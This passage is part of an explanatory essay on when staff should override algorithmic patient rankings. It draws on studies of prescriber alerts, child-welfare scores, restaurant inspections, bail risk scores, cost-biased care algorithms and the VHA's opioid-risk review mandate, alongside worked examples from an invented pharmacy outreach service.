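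A pharmacist using an outreach ranking is in a similar position if the software shows a summary beside each name. When the summary leaves out the same facts as the score, the pharmacist's agreement adds little evidence that the ranking is right. Opening the full record or phoning the patient gives the pharmacist a better chance of noticing an error.

### Alerts, which prescribers mostly dismiss

Staff seem to reject alerts about single prescriptions, like those in Lyell and colleagues' experiment, much more often than Utah's proposed renewals. Pharmacy Times' *The Safety Net* (2026) states that pharmacists may override 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. If so, pharmacists would be far more willing to reject a computer's advice than anything above suggests.

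The figure describes overrides by prescribers, chiefly physicians, rather than pharmacists. It comes from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies of alerts that appeared during prescribing. Pharmacists appear in the review mainly as assessors of whether the overrides were appropriate. They did this, alone or with others, in nine of the 12 studies for which the review lists the assessors.

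The two ends of the range are also overall rates from two separate studies, so they don't describe how individual clinicians differ. The rates depend heavily on the type of alert and the setting:

- In one study of outpatient prescribing, clinicians overrode 28.6% of alerts about duplicate drugs but 85% of those that suggested a drug from the approved list.
- In another study, they overrode 94% of drug-interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards.

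A hospital's overall override rate averages over differences this large, so a change in the mix of alerts could raise or lower it by tens of percentage points even if no clinician behaved differently.

Most of these data are from 2000 to 2017, and alert systems may have improved since. In the study with the highest override rate, prescribers followed fewer than 4% of alerts, while Utah's physicians accepted 91% of proposed renewals.

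### Why proposals fare better than alerts

Alerts are frequent, and many are irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, a study of hospital records from 2019 and 2020, found about one alert for every ten medication orders (39,286 alerts on 374,133 orders). The researchers examined 382 alerts in detail and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had picked types of alert that physicians often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher overall.

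A physician who dismissed all 382 of these alerts without reading them would have been right about 93% of the time. A pharmacist who accepted every FeelBetter warning without reading it would have matched the Boston reviewers on 89%. Staff who check nothing can therefore have a very low acceptance rate in one place and a very high one in another, and in both places their decisions would look reasonable on average.

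An alert that physicians follow is not necessarily relevant. They did not override 182 of the 382 alerts in the sample, but only 28 of the 382 were relevant, so at least 154 of the 182 were irrelevant.

Effort also affects how often staff override an algorithm. A prescriber can typically dismiss an alert by clicking past it or picking a reason from a list, but following it may mean choosing another drug and restarting the order. In Utah, agreeing is easier, because a physician who disagrees has to ask for more information and a colleague then looks at the case.

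The default probably also affects how often staff override. An alert arrives after the prescriber has chosen a drug, so dismissing it lets the original plan go ahead. A proposed renewal arrives before the physician has decided anything, and it becomes the plan unless the physician objects. Clinicians who tend to go with the default would therefore override most alerts and accept most renewals.

None of these studies varied one factor while holding the others constant, so they don't show how much each contributes. The alert format alone doesn't make people dismiss warnings, since the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' study usually followed false ones, perhaps because they saw only a few warnings and hadn't already had months of irrelevant ones.

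An outreach ranking resembles Utah's proposed renewals in some respects. The pharmacist starts the shift with the next name already on the screen and can follow the list without making a decision. Overriding it takes time, because the pharmacist has to read the record and find someone better to call. We should therefore expect pharmacists to accept most of the ranking.

False alarms, by contrast, discourage staff from relying on the ranking. If pharmacists lose faith in a list that often sends them to patients who don't need a call, they may skip names instead of openly overriding the list, because skipping a name is easier than removing it. The recorded override rate could then stay near zero even if the team had largely stopped using the ranking.

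### The same rate with opposite results

Suppose that two teams in the invented service each drop ten of the top 100 patients and call ten of those ranked 101 to 150 instead. Team A replaces ten patients who would not have benefited with ten who do. Team B does the reverse. For comparison, Team C makes ten random swaps, and Team D follows the list exactly.

| Team | Swaps | Share of the top 100 called | Calls that benefit the patient |
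|---|---|---|---|
| A: swaps well | 10 | 90% | 55 |
| B: swaps badly | 10 | 90% | 35 |
| C: swaps at random | 10 | 90% | 43.5 on average |
| D: follows the list | 0 | 100% | 45 |

Teams A and B both have a 90% acceptance rate, but Team A helps 20 more patients out of 100 calls. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate could not tell which team helped more patients.

Team C does slightly worse than Team D because the ranking is better than chance. On average, 4.5 of every ten patients in the top 100 would benefit from a call, compared with three of every ten in ranks 101 to 150. Each random swap therefore loses an average of 0.15 useful calls. Telling staff to override more often would make this service worse unless they can choose patients better than the ranking does.

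The same ten swaps can suggest more or less independence from the algorithm, depending on the denominator. The teams accepted 90% of the 100 proposed calls. Each swap dropped one patient and added another, so the teams departed from the ranking for 20 of the 150 patients on the screen and accepted it for 87%. Across all 2,000 ranked patients, they accepted it for 99%, although they never saw 1,850 of those patients.

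## When staff override, are they right?

A real team can't tell whether its swaps resemble Team A's or Team B's, because it learns only about the patients it calls. When a pharmacist drops the patient at rank 30 to call the one at rank 120, the team learns whether the patient at rank 120 needed help but not whether the patient at rank 30 did, so it can't judge whether the override was right.

### The patient nobody called

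If the pharmacists made 1,000 such swaps at random, on average 45% of the patients they dropped from the top 100 would have benefited from a call, compared with 30% of the replacements from ranks 101 to 150.

| | Dropped patient would have benefited | Dropped patient would not have benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement benefits | 135 (no change) | 165 (gain) |
| Replacement does not benefit | 315 (loss) | 385 (no change) |

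The team called the replacements, so it can tell the two rows apart, but not the columns. From its records, it would see 300 useful calls made on the pharmacists' own initiative, which might look like a good result. It would not see that only 165 of those calls were improvements, or that in another 315 swaps someone lost a useful call.

Hospital data may show that the dropped patient was later admitted, but not whether a call would have prevented the admission.

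Whether staff appear to beat an algorithm can depend entirely on what is assumed about the outcomes nobody observed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared bail judges with an algorithm that predicts which defendants will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The court released 83% of defendants, so their behavior is known, but nobody can know what the other 17% would have done if released. The study found that 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm if all of those detained defendants would have behaved well, and that none did if all of them would have misbehaved. In the invented service, 95% of patients get no call, so the unknown share is far larger.

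### A fault in a child-welfare score

The best evidence that staff can recognise wrong scores comes from an accident involving software used by the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there listen to allegations of abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each case, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them software that uses administrative records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely somebody is to report the family again. The software turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", although the worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

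Some of the software's live database queries wrongly returned zeros, including for families' past contact with child welfare. The displayed score was usually right or nearly right, but sometimes it was far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared what workers did when the displayed score was correct, too low or too high. Their data covered 11,802 referrals. They left out cases that the county was legally required to investigate or was already investigating, since workers had no choice to make there.

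The workers did pay attention to the software. They screened in about 45% of referrals both before and after it arrived, but chose different ones. Among referrals whose correct score made screening in mandatory, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also noticed many scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Among cases whose correct score made them mandatory, workers were as likely to screen in those with a displayed removal score more than 12 points too low as those correctly shown as mandatory.

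The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Among the cases that workers screened in with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened services for more than half of those whose displayed score was lower than it should have been, but for only 15% of the others. Nobody investigated the cases that workers screened out, so the number of children they missed is unknown.

The results were less encouraging when scores were too high. Workers screened in 57% of the cases mistakenly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. Below the top scores, they didn't clearly treat overestimated cases differently from correctly scored ones. Because nobody knows how many of the mislabelled cases the same workers would have screened in without a score, the 57% could reflect automation bias, ordinary caution about children or reluctance to ask a supervisor.

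De-Arteaga and colleagues point out several things that probably helped the workers. The workers had heard the call, could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct, and had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The screen showed only a score, without the inputs behind it. Displaying the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have led workers to think they didn't need to open the records.

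The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model should have calculated, so it shows that people can work around a computing fault. It is much weaker evidence that they can spot the mistakes of a model that is working as designed. The recalculated scores may also include information that arrived later, such as who had harmed the child. If an investigation added that information, the original score could look too low because the worker had screened the case in. De-Arteaga and colleagues think later information affected the scores much less than the false zeros did.

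A pharmacist reviewing a patient on the screen is in a similar position to the call workers if she opens the full record, where a discharge letter might describe a hospital stay that the software missed. But every case in Allegheny County reached a worker because somebody had phoned about a child, and nobody phones the pharmacy about most of the patients far down the list. A pharmacist who has only ever worked from a ranking may also be worse at reading a record without one.

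### Inspectors and radiologists who chose their own order

Restaurant inspection resembles outreach more closely, because inspectors can't visit every place on their list. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues worked with Boston's inspection department to test three ways of choosing restaurants in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (2019). A later draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2022), gives the details.

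Inspectors ranked the restaurants in their area in the order they planned to visit them. A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and a more complex one also used data from the review site Yelp. For eight weeks in early 2016, the department gave each inspector a list that mixed the top choices from all three rankings in random order. It asked inspectors to work down the list and told them that it had used data to add restaurants likely to have violations, but didn't mention algorithms.

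The inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, but 27% to 29% of those that only one of the algorithms had ranked there. Favoring their own choices made their inspections much less effective at finding violations. Among the restaurants they visited, their own choices averaged 6.8 violation points, about five fewer than the algorithms' choices. A minor fault counts as one point and a serious risk of food poisoning as five. The simple algorithm did about as well as the complex one, though the pilot was too small to rule out a real difference between them.

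Inspectors most often said they overrode the list because it ignored travelling distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors had often skipped an algorithm's choice that was closer than the restaurant they went to next. The inspectors' choices weren't significantly more overdue for inspection either. In the published version, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) are slightly more favourable to the inspectors and accept that they were partly pursuing other goals, but still find that they did not substantially improve on the algorithms overall.

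Here too, the comparison is incomplete, because nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were. If inspectors skipped the algorithms' choices that they knew to be clean, they missed fewer violations by overriding than the averages suggest. The researchers found no sign that inspectors had visited only the highest-ranked of the algorithms' choices, but that doesn't rule it out. The inspectors had also ranked restaurants by when they planned to visit, which may not reflect how many violations they expected to find.

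Departing from an order can also waste time. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and colleagues, 2018) analysed 2.4 million scans read by radiologists who could pick any case from their queue. The prescribed order was first in, first out, not a risk ranking. Radiologists tended to jump to quick cases or group similar ones. Cases were assigned to queues at random, so some radiologists happened to have more opportunities to do this than others, which helped the researchers separate the effect of reordering from the effect of the cases.

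According to the trade publication Health Imaging, reordering cases lengthened radiologists' reading times by 13% and took up 2,494 hours of the practice's time a year. Radiologists read faster when similar cases happened to follow one another, but not when they went looking for similar cases, apparently because searching took more time than grouping the cases saved.

Experience reduced the penalty only slowly. In one model in their online appendix, Ibanez and colleagues estimate that a radiologist at the start of the study period took about 8% longer on a case taken out of order, and that this penalty shrank slightly with every thousand cases read. At that rate, the penalty would take more than 200,000 cases to disappear. Experienced radiologists nevertheless reordered their queues more often than new radiologists did.

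The study measured speed, so it doesn't show whether urgent patients got their results sooner. An outreach call also takes much longer than reading most scans, so a moment spent choosing a patient slows the work less. Still, if the pharmacists in the invented service spent three extra minutes choosing each patient, they would have time for about 90 calls instead of 100, and their choices would have to be good enough to make up for the ten lost calls.

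Staff may also reorder work to suit themselves. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* describes a platform where radiologists picked scans from a shared pool. They returned results significantly faster for lower-priority scans that paid well for the work involved. Pharmacists don't usually earn more for an easy call, but a daily target for completed calls could give them a similar reason to prefer patients who answer the phone and have simple problems.

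### Judges who departed from a risk score

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues comes closest to measuring whether individual overrides were correct. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges saw two risk scores, each from 1 to 6, and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. They could override the recommendation for any reason.

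A strict judge and a lenient judge will override the same algorithm in different directions even if they both agree with it about who is riskier. To remove the effect of leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

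The judge had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, so how they would have behaved if released was unknown. The court's rota assigned judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers compared misconduct across judges with different release rates to estimate what would have happened if judges had released everyone below a given score.

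By this estimate, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The data were too noisy to identify the better judges reliably, and the good and bad judges had similar levels of experience.

Making people comply wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

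Bail judges have an unusually narrow task. The law in this city required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, which the algorithm also predicted. A pharmacist has to consider who would benefit from a call, and the home healthcare trial suggested that those may not be the patients at highest risk. Pharmacists may therefore have more good reasons to override than the judges did.

### What pharmacy studies can tell us

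No pharmacy study seems to have followed overridden patients in this way. Instead, researchers have asked clinicians to read records and judge who needed help or which warnings mattered.

Bishop, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of an algorithm to prioritize patients for comprehensive medication management*, tested an algorithm for choosing patients whose whole list of medicines needs attention. The algorithm used insurance claims to assess the complexity of each patient's medicines and the risk of side effects, then sorted patients into four groups, from very likely to very unlikely to need comprehensive medication management. Three clinicians independently reviewed each of 180 records and judged that 90% of patients in the "very likely" group needed the service, compared with 5% in the "very unlikely" group.

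So a pharmacist would need a good reason to disagree with the algorithm about a patient in the top or bottom group. By these clinicians' standards, dropping someone from the top group without knowing anything more would be a mistake nine times out of ten. Most of the disagreements were probably in the two middle groups.

Overall, the agreement between the algorithm and the clinicians had a kappa of 0.6, where 0 means two sets of judgements agree no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agree. This figure does not measure how much the three clinicians agreed with one another, which matters just as much for judging overrides. If clinicians reading the same record often disagree, some of the algorithm's apparent errors are differences of opinion, and an override that one pharmacist thinks necessary will look like a mistake to another.

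Expert reviews of medication alerts have a different weakness. A high share of justified overrides may show only that the alerts were bad. In the hospital study of 382 alerts, the reviewers found so few relevant ones that at least 172 of the physicians' 200 overrides (86%) must have been justified. Dismissing every alert unread would have given a similar figure.

Clinicians may also depart from medication guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Measurable differences in how much patients would gain from treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and many physicians chose no better than at random. But Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines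 less often than other patients do. Physicians may know when a guideline doesn't suit them, or they may just be more confident about ignoring it.

### Facts missing from the score

Having information that the algorithm lacks does not seem to be enough to make staff overrides accurate. It is the simplest explanation for the good results in Allegheny County, where call workers had heard the caller and could look up the history that the software had lost. But the judges did not do well, even though their reports also contained details that the algorithm didn't use, such as a full description of the charges and notes from a pretrial officer, who could mention signs of mental illness or a threat to a witness.

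Angelova and colleagues tested how judges used such details. They built a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the data that the original algorithm used, so it acted as a copy of the judge without the extra facts. The better judges outperformed their copies, so the extra facts seem to have helped them. The worse judges did worse than their copies, which suggests that trying to use such facts made their decisions less accurate.

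In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to having an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people. A pharmacist could easily make the same kind of mistake. If one patient on an anticoagulant had a serious bleed last week, the pharmacist might move every patient on that drug up the list, although the bleed is almost no evidence of the others' risk.

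The inspectors' extra knowledge seems to have been less useful than that of the call workers in Allegheny County, who knew something about the particular family. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors expected more violations at chains, seafood restaurants and older or cheaper places. These are beliefs about types of restaurant, and an algorithm with years of inspection results can usually estimate such general patterns better than a person can.

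Having the facts doesn't guarantee that staff will use them, either. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that advised American immigration officers whether to detain people. In June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release and recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override it. They presumably had the same sorts of facts about each person as before. They may have taken the change as an instruction from their agency, in which case their compliance wasn't automation bias. Even so, their power to override did little to correct the tool.

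An override therefore seems most likely to help when a pharmacist knows a specific fact about the patient that directly affects the need for a call and is not already in the score. A note that the cardiologist stopped the patient's blood-pressure tablets meets these conditions. A recent hospital admission may not, because many scores already include it, and a pharmacist who moves the patient up for that reason would then be counting it twice. Most of the reasons that Dublin pharmacists gave for changing the order, such as a nurse's request or a new admission's unchecked medicines, seem to meet the conditions, but nobody tested whether the patients they saw first had the greater need.

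How strong the fact has to be depends on the patient's place in the ranking. In the invented service, a fact justifies replacing an average patient in the top 100 with one from the next 50 if it is at least about twice as common among patients who would benefit as among those who wouldn't. Even a fairly weak clue could be enough.

The pharmacist needs much stronger evidence to move up the patient at rank 900. Only 140 of the 1,850 patients below rank 150 would benefit, so what the pharmacist knows about her would have to be about ten times as common among those who would benefit as among those who wouldn't. A discharge letter showing a new anticoagulant and no follow-up might be that informative, but a feeling that she sounded worried at the counter probably wouldn't be. The pharmacist needs less evidence to displace somebody near rank 100 than to displace an average patient, since the patient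 near rank 100 probably has less to gain from a call.

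## What happens to patients whom the ranking leaves out?

In the invented service, staff see only the first 150 of 2,000 names, which limits how many patients even the best overrides can help.

### The most that override can achieve

If the team follows the list, its 100 calls reach 45 of the 200 patients who would benefit. Now suppose the pharmacists read the records of all 150 patients on the screen and can always tell whether a call would help. They call the 60 who would benefit and have 40 calls left, but nobody else on the screen needs one.

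Pharmacists who follow the list therefore miss 155 patients, and perfect overrides would catch only 15 of them. The other 140 would get no call even if nobody on the team had automation bias, unless the pharmacists had other information about them, such as the letter in the inbox.

Showing more names on the screen would help, but the team needs time to read the extra records. If reading a record takes five of the statin project's 28 minutes per patient, the faultless team needs about 35 of its 46 hours to read 150 records and make 60 calls. Suppose the screen shows 300 names, and 25 of the extra 150 patients would benefit. In the remaining 11 hours, the team can read about half of the extra records and call the patients who would benefit, which brings it to about 72 useful calls. Just reading all 2,000 records would take 167 hours.

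Staff who can search the whole register don't have to read every record. A pharmacist might search for everyone who started an anticoagulant this month and has no follow-up on record. If the search finds 40 patients ranked too low to appear on the screen, and 12 of them would benefit from a call, then the search is as good a source of calls as ranks 101 to 150. But a search of the same data has the same gaps as the score. It would not find the woman at rank 900, whose new anticoagulant appears only on a scanned page.

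Her daughter or a ward nurse could still refer her by ringing the pharmacy, whatever the data contain. Suppose referrals bring in 20 patients from below the screen and half of them would benefit. The faultless team has calls to spare, so it gains ten useful calls. A team that otherwise follows the list has to drop 20 patients, and if those are average for the top 100, it gains ten useful calls but loses nine. Patients are also more likely to be referred if they have attentive relatives or are confident enough to ask.

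| What the team does | Patients helped | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the list | 45 | 155 |
| Reviews 150 names faultlessly | 60 | 140 |
| Reviews a 300-name screen faultlessly, as far as time allows | about 72 | about 128 |
| Reviews 150 names and 40 search results faultlessly | 72 | 128 |
| Reviews 150 names and 20 referrals faultlessly | 70 | 130 |

Even a team that knew the needs of all 2,000 patients would leave 100 who need a call without one, because it has time to call only 100. More staff would help those patients, but better overrides would not add time for calls.

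### A score that predicted cost instead of need

The best-documented case of a ranking that left out people in need comes from an American hospital programme that gave patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the commercial score that the hospital used to choose patients. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

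The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care physicians, gave the physicians information from the patients' records and insurance claims, and asked them to consider whether each patient would benefit. The physicians' role was much like that of a pharmacist working from a long screening list.

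The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference in cost to barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust in health care.

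At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and blood sugar than White patients with the same score. Based on other studies, the difference in blood pressure would correspond to 7.6% higher mortality and the difference in blood sugar to 30% higher mortality. These figures indicate how much illness the score overlooked, but they don't measure how many deaths the programme could have prevented.

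To estimate the effect of the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Physicians could have corrected some of this through their own choices. The researchers compared the patients who actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen in other ways:

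| How patients were chosen | Black share |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% |

Actual enrolment was only 0.9 percentage points higher than if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Choosing by predicted health would have added 10.9 points, about 12 times as much. According to the paper, doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the P value for their contribution was 0.83, so even that correction could be due to chance.

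The cut-off does not seem to have been the main obstacle here. The hospital referred nearly half its patients to physicians, but most of the possible correction did not happen. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised the Black share of those chosen to 26.9% without changing how many came from each part of the ranking. A pharmacy that has its pharmacists review more of the ranking could get the same result if they don't pick out the patients whom the score underrates.

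The physicians are not to blame for all of this, because enrolment also depended on factors such as the patient's practice, insurance and place of residence. The data do not distinguish patients whom a physician considered and turned down from those the physician never considered.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. The maker and the researchers then kept the same inputs but trained the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost. By their measure, this cut the bias by 84%. They planned to build the change into a later version, but no published follow-up seems to show how many hospitals now use it.

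*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later paper that revisits the case, still describes future spending as a common prediction target for such algorithms. Much of the reform since 2019 has instead addressed the use of race in clinical formulas. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes how medical societies have been removing race from these formulas, including those for diagnosing lung disease. Removing race would not have helped here, because the algorithm never used it.

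### Medicines and test results that the score does not read

Pharmacy rankings can also place patients too low because data are missing, as the Scottish pharmacists feared. *Automated Decision Support For Community Mental Health Services* describes this problem in an Australian clinic's dashboard, which flags patients who may need follow-up about their medicines. Some patients had no data because they had opted out of the national record, and others because somebody had misspelt their name or entered the wrong insurance number. Pharmacies also uploaded some records late, so the software sometimes flagged medicines as missing when only their records were late.

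The dashboard listed every patient at the clinic, including those without data, so staff could notice when data was missing. Receptionists began asking patients for their insurance details.

A tool can also treat missing data as a warning sign. Hospital Pharmacy Europe describes one at NHS Ayrshire and Arran, a Scottish health board, that took account of missing allergy information and patients with no prescriptions. A blank record would then bring a patient to a pharmacist's attention instead of making the patient look healthy.

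Test results cause similar trouble. Johns, Guendouz and colleagues (2025) trained two models at Strasbourg's university hospital to predict which prescribed medicines would need a pharmacist's intervention. The models used eight blood tests, each recorded only as missing, low, normal or high. A kidney result slightly above normal was therefore recorded the same way as one from a patient whose kidneys were failing. The result that shows how strongly warfarin is acting was missing about half the time. The listed inputs don't include the dose or the patient's other medicines, so the models had no direct way to recognise an overdose or an interaction.

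One model flagged 46% of the medicines that needed an intervention, and the other flagged 53%. Pharmacists who checked only what the more sensitive model flagged would have looked at about 16% of medicines and missed almost half of the necessary interventions. The paper also reports 98% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a tuned version. Those figures would give a combined measure of 0.93, but the paper reports 0.67 for the same version.

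The Strasbourg models also learned what counts as a problem from pharmacists' past interventions. If the pharmacists had overlooked a type of error, the models learned to treat such prescriptions as fine, and the test counted the models as correct for not flagging them. As with the cost target in the American score, training on this data can make a ranking miss the cases it should find.

### Prescriptions removed from review

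Some tools remove low-scoring cases from pharmacists' routine work altogether. In *Assessment of a hybrid decision support system using machine learning*, Levivien, Cavagna and colleagues (2022) tested one such tool at a French hospital. It combines fixed rules with a learned model to score prescriptions by how likely they are to contain a drug-related problem. The tool excluded 55% of the hospital's prescriptions from review.

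A clinical pharmacist reviewed 107 prescriptions with low scores and 313 with high scores, and found severe problems in 2.8% of the low-scoring prescriptions and 15.3% of the high-scoring ones. The tool clearly separated the two groups, but the 2.8% is only three prescriptions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8%, so the study can't show that severe problems are very rare among low-scoring prescriptions.

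Even a low miss rate adds up across so many prescriptions. If the sample is representative, pharmacists would not review 550 of every 1,000 prescriptions, and about 15 of those 550 would contain a severe problem. The 450 they do review would contain another 69 severe cases, so nearly one in five prescriptions with a severe problem would miss the routine review. Given the uncertainty in the miss rate, the number of severe cases among the 550 could be anywhere from about three to 44.

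The paper gives a more favorable figure, reporting that the tool detected 94% of severe problems and conventional warning software detected 20%. The 94% seems to be the unadjusted rate in the sample, where three-quarters of the prescriptions had high scores, compared with fewer than half in the hospital as a whole. Adjusting for this difference lowers the figure to about 82%.

In its existing form, the tool could not have detected two of the three severe errors among the low scores. It did not use anti-Xa activity, a blood test that checks the effect of heparin and some other anticoagulants, and it could not use free text that might have revealed an unsuitable antibiotic dose. A pharmacist who opened these prescriptions might have noticed the problem, but the low scores gave pharmacists no routine reason to open them. No later evaluation of what this tool leaves out seems to have been published.

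### Compared with what pharmacists did before

Supporters of rankings can reply that pharmacists never saw every patient anyway, and in hospitals, at least, they are largely right. The Scottish pharmacists in Clifford and colleagues' focus groups made the same point. Abuzour, Hoad-Reddick and colleagues (2020) report in *Patient prioritisation for hospital pharmacy services* that, within 24 hours of admission, British hospital pharmacy teams checked only 68% of inpatients' medicines against what the patients took at home, short of the 100% standard.

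The French tool also does much better than random selection. If pharmacists had time to review 450 of every 1,000 prescriptions, they would see about 38 of the 84 with severe problems by picking at random, and 69 by following the tool. A hospital that could not review every prescription would be making a mistake if it rejected the tool because of the 15 it misses.

Pharmacy services also left out some patients before rankings were computed. Some pharmacists told Abuzour and colleagues that patients had come to harm on maternity wards and day surgery units without a full pharmacy service. One hospital developed an automatic risk score after a patient died. A score that covers every ward can bring patients on these wards to a pharmacist's attention for the first time.

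Software may also let a team review more. In a case published by the European Association of Hospital Pharmacists (EAHP), a hospital reports that its review rate rose from 65% to 94% with the same number of staff after it introduced an AI tool. It also reports that the number of medicines assessed rose from 17,000 to more than 2.6 million over 17 months. The same number of staff can't have examined more than 150 times as many medicines with the same care, so the software presumably did much of the assessment.

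When a ranking replaces a fuller service, a hospital can't defend it by saying that nobody saw the low-priority patients before. The UK Clinical Pharmacy Association (UKCPA) describes a hospital that moved from reviewing all patients daily to prioritising more than 200 patients by need and risk. If its pharmacists really had been seeing everyone, the low-priority patients lost a daily review, though they may not have needed it, and the pharmacists may have used the time better elsewhere.

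Few British hospitals had formally evaluated their rankings when Abuzour and colleagues asked, so it is hard to say how often rankings improve on earlier practice. To evaluate its ranking, a hospital would need to know what pharmacists found before it introduced the ranking and what they miss now, for instance by checking a sample of patients below the cut-off.

Rankings can also leave out the same people repeatedly. If the invented team followed its ranking every month, a patient who stayed at rank 900 would never get a call, however long she needed one. If the team instead called 100 patients at random each month, every patient would have a 5% monthly chance of a call, and after a year 46% would have had at least one. But the random calls would help only ten patients who needed a call each month, compared with 45 under the ranking.

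The team could avoid this by taking patients off the list for a year after calling them. If the scores stayed the same, the team would reach rank 900 in the ninth month. But patients at the top who needed a second call would have to wait for it.

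## Does compulsory review change decisions and outcomes?

The easiest way to override a ranking is to skip a patient without saying so. A health service can try to prevent this by requiring staff to review every patient above a cut-off. In 2018, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US military veterans, introduced this requirement for patients taking opioid painkillers. It later lowered the cut-off at different times in randomly chosen medical centres, and the resulting trial is the best evidence on compulsory review of patients selected by software.

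### A cut-off moved at random

Every night, the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) software estimates each opioid patient's chance of an overdose or a suicide-related event. It bases the estimate on past overdoses and suicide-related events, prescriptions, and diagnoses, including mental illness and addiction. Clinicians see the estimate as a percentage and a label from "low" to "very high", next to the patient's risk factors, upcoming appointments and existing safety measures.

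The VHA required each medical centre to have a team from several professions review every patient labelled "very high". According to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019), the reviewers judge the patient's risk using the STORM screen and other data, such as state records of controlled-drug prescriptions. They then decide whether the patient needs anything more, such as a referral to a pain specialist or a kit of naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. They record the review in a standard note.

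At first, "very high" meant a predicted risk above 16.56%, which covered the top 1% of patients nationally. VHA lowered the threshold to 6.09%, which covered the top 5%, at half of its 140 centres in February 2019 and at the other half in August. Staff saw the label beside more names, but VHA did not announce the change.

Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*, followed 44,042 patients between the two thresholds for up to 127 days. Of these, 32,197 entered the study while their centre still used the old threshold, so the mandate did not cover them, and 11,845 entered after the change. The trial left out the top 1% of patients by risk, who were always covered, so it can't show whether reviewing them helps.

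The table gives the unadjusted results.

| | Without the mandate | With the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Team review on record | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| Average number of safety measures | 2.65 | 2.99 |
| Opioid overdose | 1.02% | 1.01% |
| Suicide-related event | 0.70% | 0.97% |
| Accidental fall | 6.91% | 7.34% |
| Death from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% |

The mandate clearly led to more reviews, but seven in ten of the patients it covered still had no review on record. Strombotne and colleagues report that the longer list strained clinicians' time at many centres. Centres had done much better when the rule covered only the top 1%. Rogal, Chinman and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout*, found that the median centre completed 71% of its reviews between July and September 2018, when a typical centre had about 18 to do. The two studies measured completion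 differently, and Rogal and colleagues had data for only 89 centres, but the contrast suggests that compliance is much lower when a mandate covers more patients than staff have time to review.

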